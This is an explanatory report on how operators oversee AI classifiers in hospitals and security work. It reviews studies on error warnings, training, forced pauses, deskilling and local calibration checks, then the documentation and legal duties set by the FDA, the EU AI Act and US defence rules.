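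*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes methods that get people to consider the evidence themselves from methods that help them understand the AI and its reliability. For catching errors in single cases, explanations are better supported when they direct operators to evidence that is easier to check than the task is to do. Most of that support comes from experiments with mazes and factual questions, while the clinical experiments described above tested heatmaps or had no comparison group without explanations. A hospital or security team that wants to use such explanations should first mix known errors into a set of past cases and count how many of those errors its staff reject with and without the explanations.

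## Training, documentation and legal duties

An organisation that cannot change its classifier can still influence how operators use it. The easiest step is to tell them in advance how often the classifier is wrong.

### What a briefing can do

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked 175 university students to act as clinicians and sort tissue images as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on which of two cell colours was more common. The AI's advice was wrong on 10 of 60 images, and those 10 all had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. The groups differed only in what they read beforehand.

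| What students read about the AI | Students | Errors on the images where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 64 | 13% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 52 | 20% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 59 | 29% |

Only the first and last groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the images. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the experiment doesn't establish that either wording works better. The warning also did no harm on images where the AI was right, but students could do this task almost perfectly alone, so doubting the AI had little downside. Operators who need the classifier's help might reject correct outputs after the same warning.

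Students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was closer to the true figure of 17% than those of the other two groups, yet they had followed the AI's errors most often. Knowing how often a classifier errs does not tell an operator which outputs to doubt. A briefing that named the troublesome mix of colours might have helped more, but Vicente and Matute did not test one.

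In an experiment with 198 adults, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the misleading images from about 30% to 17%. In the next experiment, with 243 adults, the error rate was 35% without the warning and 32% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who did the same task without AI were wrong on 4% of those images. A standard disclaimer is therefore weak protection against misleading AI advice while that advice is on the screen.

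### Practice on failures

Training can also let people see the system fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience rare failures of an automated aid while learning to run a simulated plant. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. Vicente and Matute note that early failures also made people more cautious in some later experiments, but can discourage them from using a useful system.

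Operators need enough practice cases to learn the classifier's different error patterns. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, 100 ordinary cases contain about five errors, which is too few to teach several patterns. A trainer can include a higher proportion of errors than operators will see at work, but should then tell them the real error rate so that they don't become too suspicious of the classifier.

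Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, want military training to cover people's habits of trust as well as the system's limits. They cite drivers who drove faster and followed other cars more closely when they had anti-lock brakes. They also recommend evaluating operators continuously, as air forces do with aircrew, and introducing AI in training before relying on it in operations. They argue mostly by analogy with cars and aircraft, but regular evaluation would at least show whether the training had worked.

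### Deciding first and forced pauses

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's suggestion, or whether they see it at all. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it to appear, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

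Deciding first does not guarantee that operators will keep a correct judgment. The Swedish physicians and students who diagnosed eardrums committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's probabilities, but still gave up more than half of their correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong. A recorded first answer is still useful for measuring how accurate operators are alone and whether their changes of mind help, and developers need it to align scores with an operator's confidence.

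Pauses also take time that some operators don't have. For an image analyst with 72 seconds per decision, a 30-second pause on every case would use 42% of that time. An organisation could require a pause only when the operator's first answer and the classifier's label differ. This would save time without losing much, because a pause is least likely to help when both have made the same mistake.

### Loss of skill

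Operators can catch errors only while they can still do the task themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of cases before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

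People can also learn a classifier's mistakes and repeat them after it is switched off. After Vicente and Matute removed the AI in their last experiment, people who had used it without a warning misjudged 24% of the images it used to get wrong, compared with 15% for people who had been warned and 6% for people who had never had AI advice. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI advice, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the benefit of the warning is uncertain.

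The obvious remedy is for staff to work regularly without the classifier. If they practise on past cases with known outcomes, no current patient goes without its help, and staff learn at once whether they were right.

### Checking scores against local outcomes

The organisation using a classifier has to compare the classifier's scores with local outcomes, because the developer may never see those outcomes. In a hospital, the quality or data staff are well suited to this job. Clinicians should help to define the outcome, but they shouldn't be the only judges of their own decisions.

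For a score that should be right with frequency p, the number of cases needed to confirm it to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m².

Checking a stated 90% to within 5 points takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 140 cases at that score. If the score is right, roughly 126 of the 140 will be positive, and the count will usually fall between 119 and 133. A count of 110 would be a clear warning that the score is too high. But if only 2% of cases score near 0.9, the hospital has to process about 7,000 cases to collect 140 of them.

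The hospital should make the first check before staff rely on the scores and repeat it after any change in equipment, software or patient population. How often it is worth checking at other times depends on how quickly new cases accumulate. A department that sees 20 cases a month with scores near 0.9 needs seven months to collect 140 new ones. Frequent checks also produce false alarms, because even a perfectly calibrated score will fall outside the expected range in about one check in twenty.

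It helps to decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose that hospitals withhold, downgrade or suspend an AI system's actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. A hospital could similarly hide a score, or show it with a warning, until staff have recalibrated and retested it.

Rare outcomes make checking much harder. In the first section's example of 10,000 cases, the classifier raised 585 alarms and missed ten positives among the other 9,415 cases. If the hospital confirms diagnoses only after an alarm, it will never find those ten, and the classifier will appear to miss nothing. If it also followed up 300 random cases without an alarm, it would probably still find no positives. It could then conclude only that probably fewer than 1% of the cases without an alarm are positive, which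 allows for as many as 94 missed positives.

A second difficulty is that operators act on the scores, which changes the outcomes. Suppose 140 patients have a score of 0.9 for a dangerous complication, and 126 of them would develop it without treatment. Staff treat all 140, and treatment prevents half of the complications, so only 63 patients (45%) develop one. The score then looks 45 points too high, although it correctly gave the risk without treatment. If the hospital lowers the score to 0.45 and staff treat only patients who score above 0.5, this group will go untreated and 90% of such patients will develop the complication.

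One way to avoid this is to run the classifier for a while before launch and record its scores without showing them. The outcomes then reflect ordinary care without the classifier's influence. After launch, the hospital can use evidence that could not have been affected by treatment, such as a blood sample taken before the first dose.

### What the documentation should contain

Local checks take months, so at first an operator depends on the developer's documentation. Developers often publish a model card, a short standard description. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the format. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends a model card in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software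 Functions*, by the law firm King & Spalding, lists what the draft recommends including on a device's label. The table compares that list with what operators need to answer the five questions in the first section.

| Question | What the documentation should contain | Closest items on the FDA draft's list |
|---|---|---|
| How often is this score right? | Share of positives at each score, number of cases and base rate | Performance data and metrics |
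| Does that hold for this case? | The same figures by group, site and input quality; known kinds of error | Known limitations |
| Would a small change have altered the output? | Effects of noise, missing values and retraining | None specific |
| What drove it? | What the explanation measures, and results of tests of its faithfulness | Model architecture; metrics or visualisations that give context |
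| What do I know that was not in the input? | Every input, and relevant facts that the model never receives | Model inputs |

A developer could follow the whole list without reporting calibration, although a calibration table would fit under performance data. The draft is not binding, and the FDA put the final version on an agenda's "B-list" of topics it will address if resources allow.

Documentation often omits a model's limitations and its performance in different groups. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to report results separately for different groups and conditions. But when Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards from a public model library, the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those that developers most often left empty. Most of those models were not products for serious decisions. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues,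 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices approved between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 reported considering performance in demographic subgroups.

Even complete documentation is of little use to someone who has a minute to decide. The organisation should put the most relevant line on the screen, for example "Of 140 past cases here with a score near 0.9, 118 were positive."

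### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will regulate many of these matters, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The listed uses include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

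Under the transparency rules on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, "deployers", the organisations using a system, must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and known circumstances that could affect it. They must include information relevant to explaining an output only "where applicable", and performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The article doesn't mention calibration or uncertainty, so a provider could report 95% accuracy without saying how often predictions scored 0.9 are correct. A regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can interpret a score without this information, but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

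Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. Neither article requires calibrated scores or an estimate of uncertainty for each case.

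Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system works. It sets no minimum time per case and does not require deployers to test whether operators catch errors. People affected by a decision have a separate right to an explanation. If they ask, the deployer must describe the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains. This explanation may not help the operator, who needs the information before deciding.

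The amendment also softened some duties. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can limit requirements, including Articles 13 to 15, for some regulated products where other EU product law gives equal protection.

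### US rules on medical software and weapons

American law treats some software that advises clinicians as a medical device and exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency distinguishes the two. Software that analyses medical images always counts as a device. Other software is exempt only if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

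The full guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends showing what is known and unknown about the patient, such as missing or corrupted input values. This comes closer to covering explanation and case-by-case uncertainty than Article 13 does, but the recommendations for independent review do not mention calibration. They are not binding, and developers may meet the legal condition in another way.

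FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. In one FDA example, the agency may choose not to enforce device requirements for a tool that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events, but a tool that predicts an event within 24 hours remains a regulated device. The same reasoning would apply to a sepsis alert. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

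The 2023 version of the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status. It does not specifically require calibrated scores, uncertainty estimates or explanations of individual outputs. The directive covers weapon systems, so it generally does not apply to a classifier that only labels images for analysts, even if a commander later uses the label to choose a target.

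### Do these duties shift the blame?

Critics object that such rules make operators responsible for errors they cannot catch. Vicente and Matute warn that unfounded faith in human oversight can make developers, companies and government agencies less accountable for harm. The National Academies note that AI for medical imaging commonly advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient's safety. They call this generally inconsistent with practice in other safety-critical fields, where developers should demonstrate safety before deployment without counting on human intervention.

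The experiments support the objection. In Vicente and Matute's last experiment, people who had been warned still did far worse on the misleading images than people working without the AI. An employer could cite the warning to blame an operator who would probably have been right without the AI the employer supplied.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it places these duties on providers and deployers, not on individual operators. If an analyst lacks the training or support to question an output, the organisation may have broken Article 26. Removing the operator's power to override the classifier would not make it safer.

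The reply is right about whom the Act names, but an organisation can easily meet the duty formally without making oversight effective. An analyst with 72 seconds and an override button has the authority to reject a label but may not have time to find a reason to. The FDA's approach to urgent decisions is better because it doesn't count a clinician's review as a safeguard when there is no time for one. Regulators could extend this principle by letting an organisation cite human oversight as a safeguard only if it has measured how many known errors its operators catch at their normal working speed.
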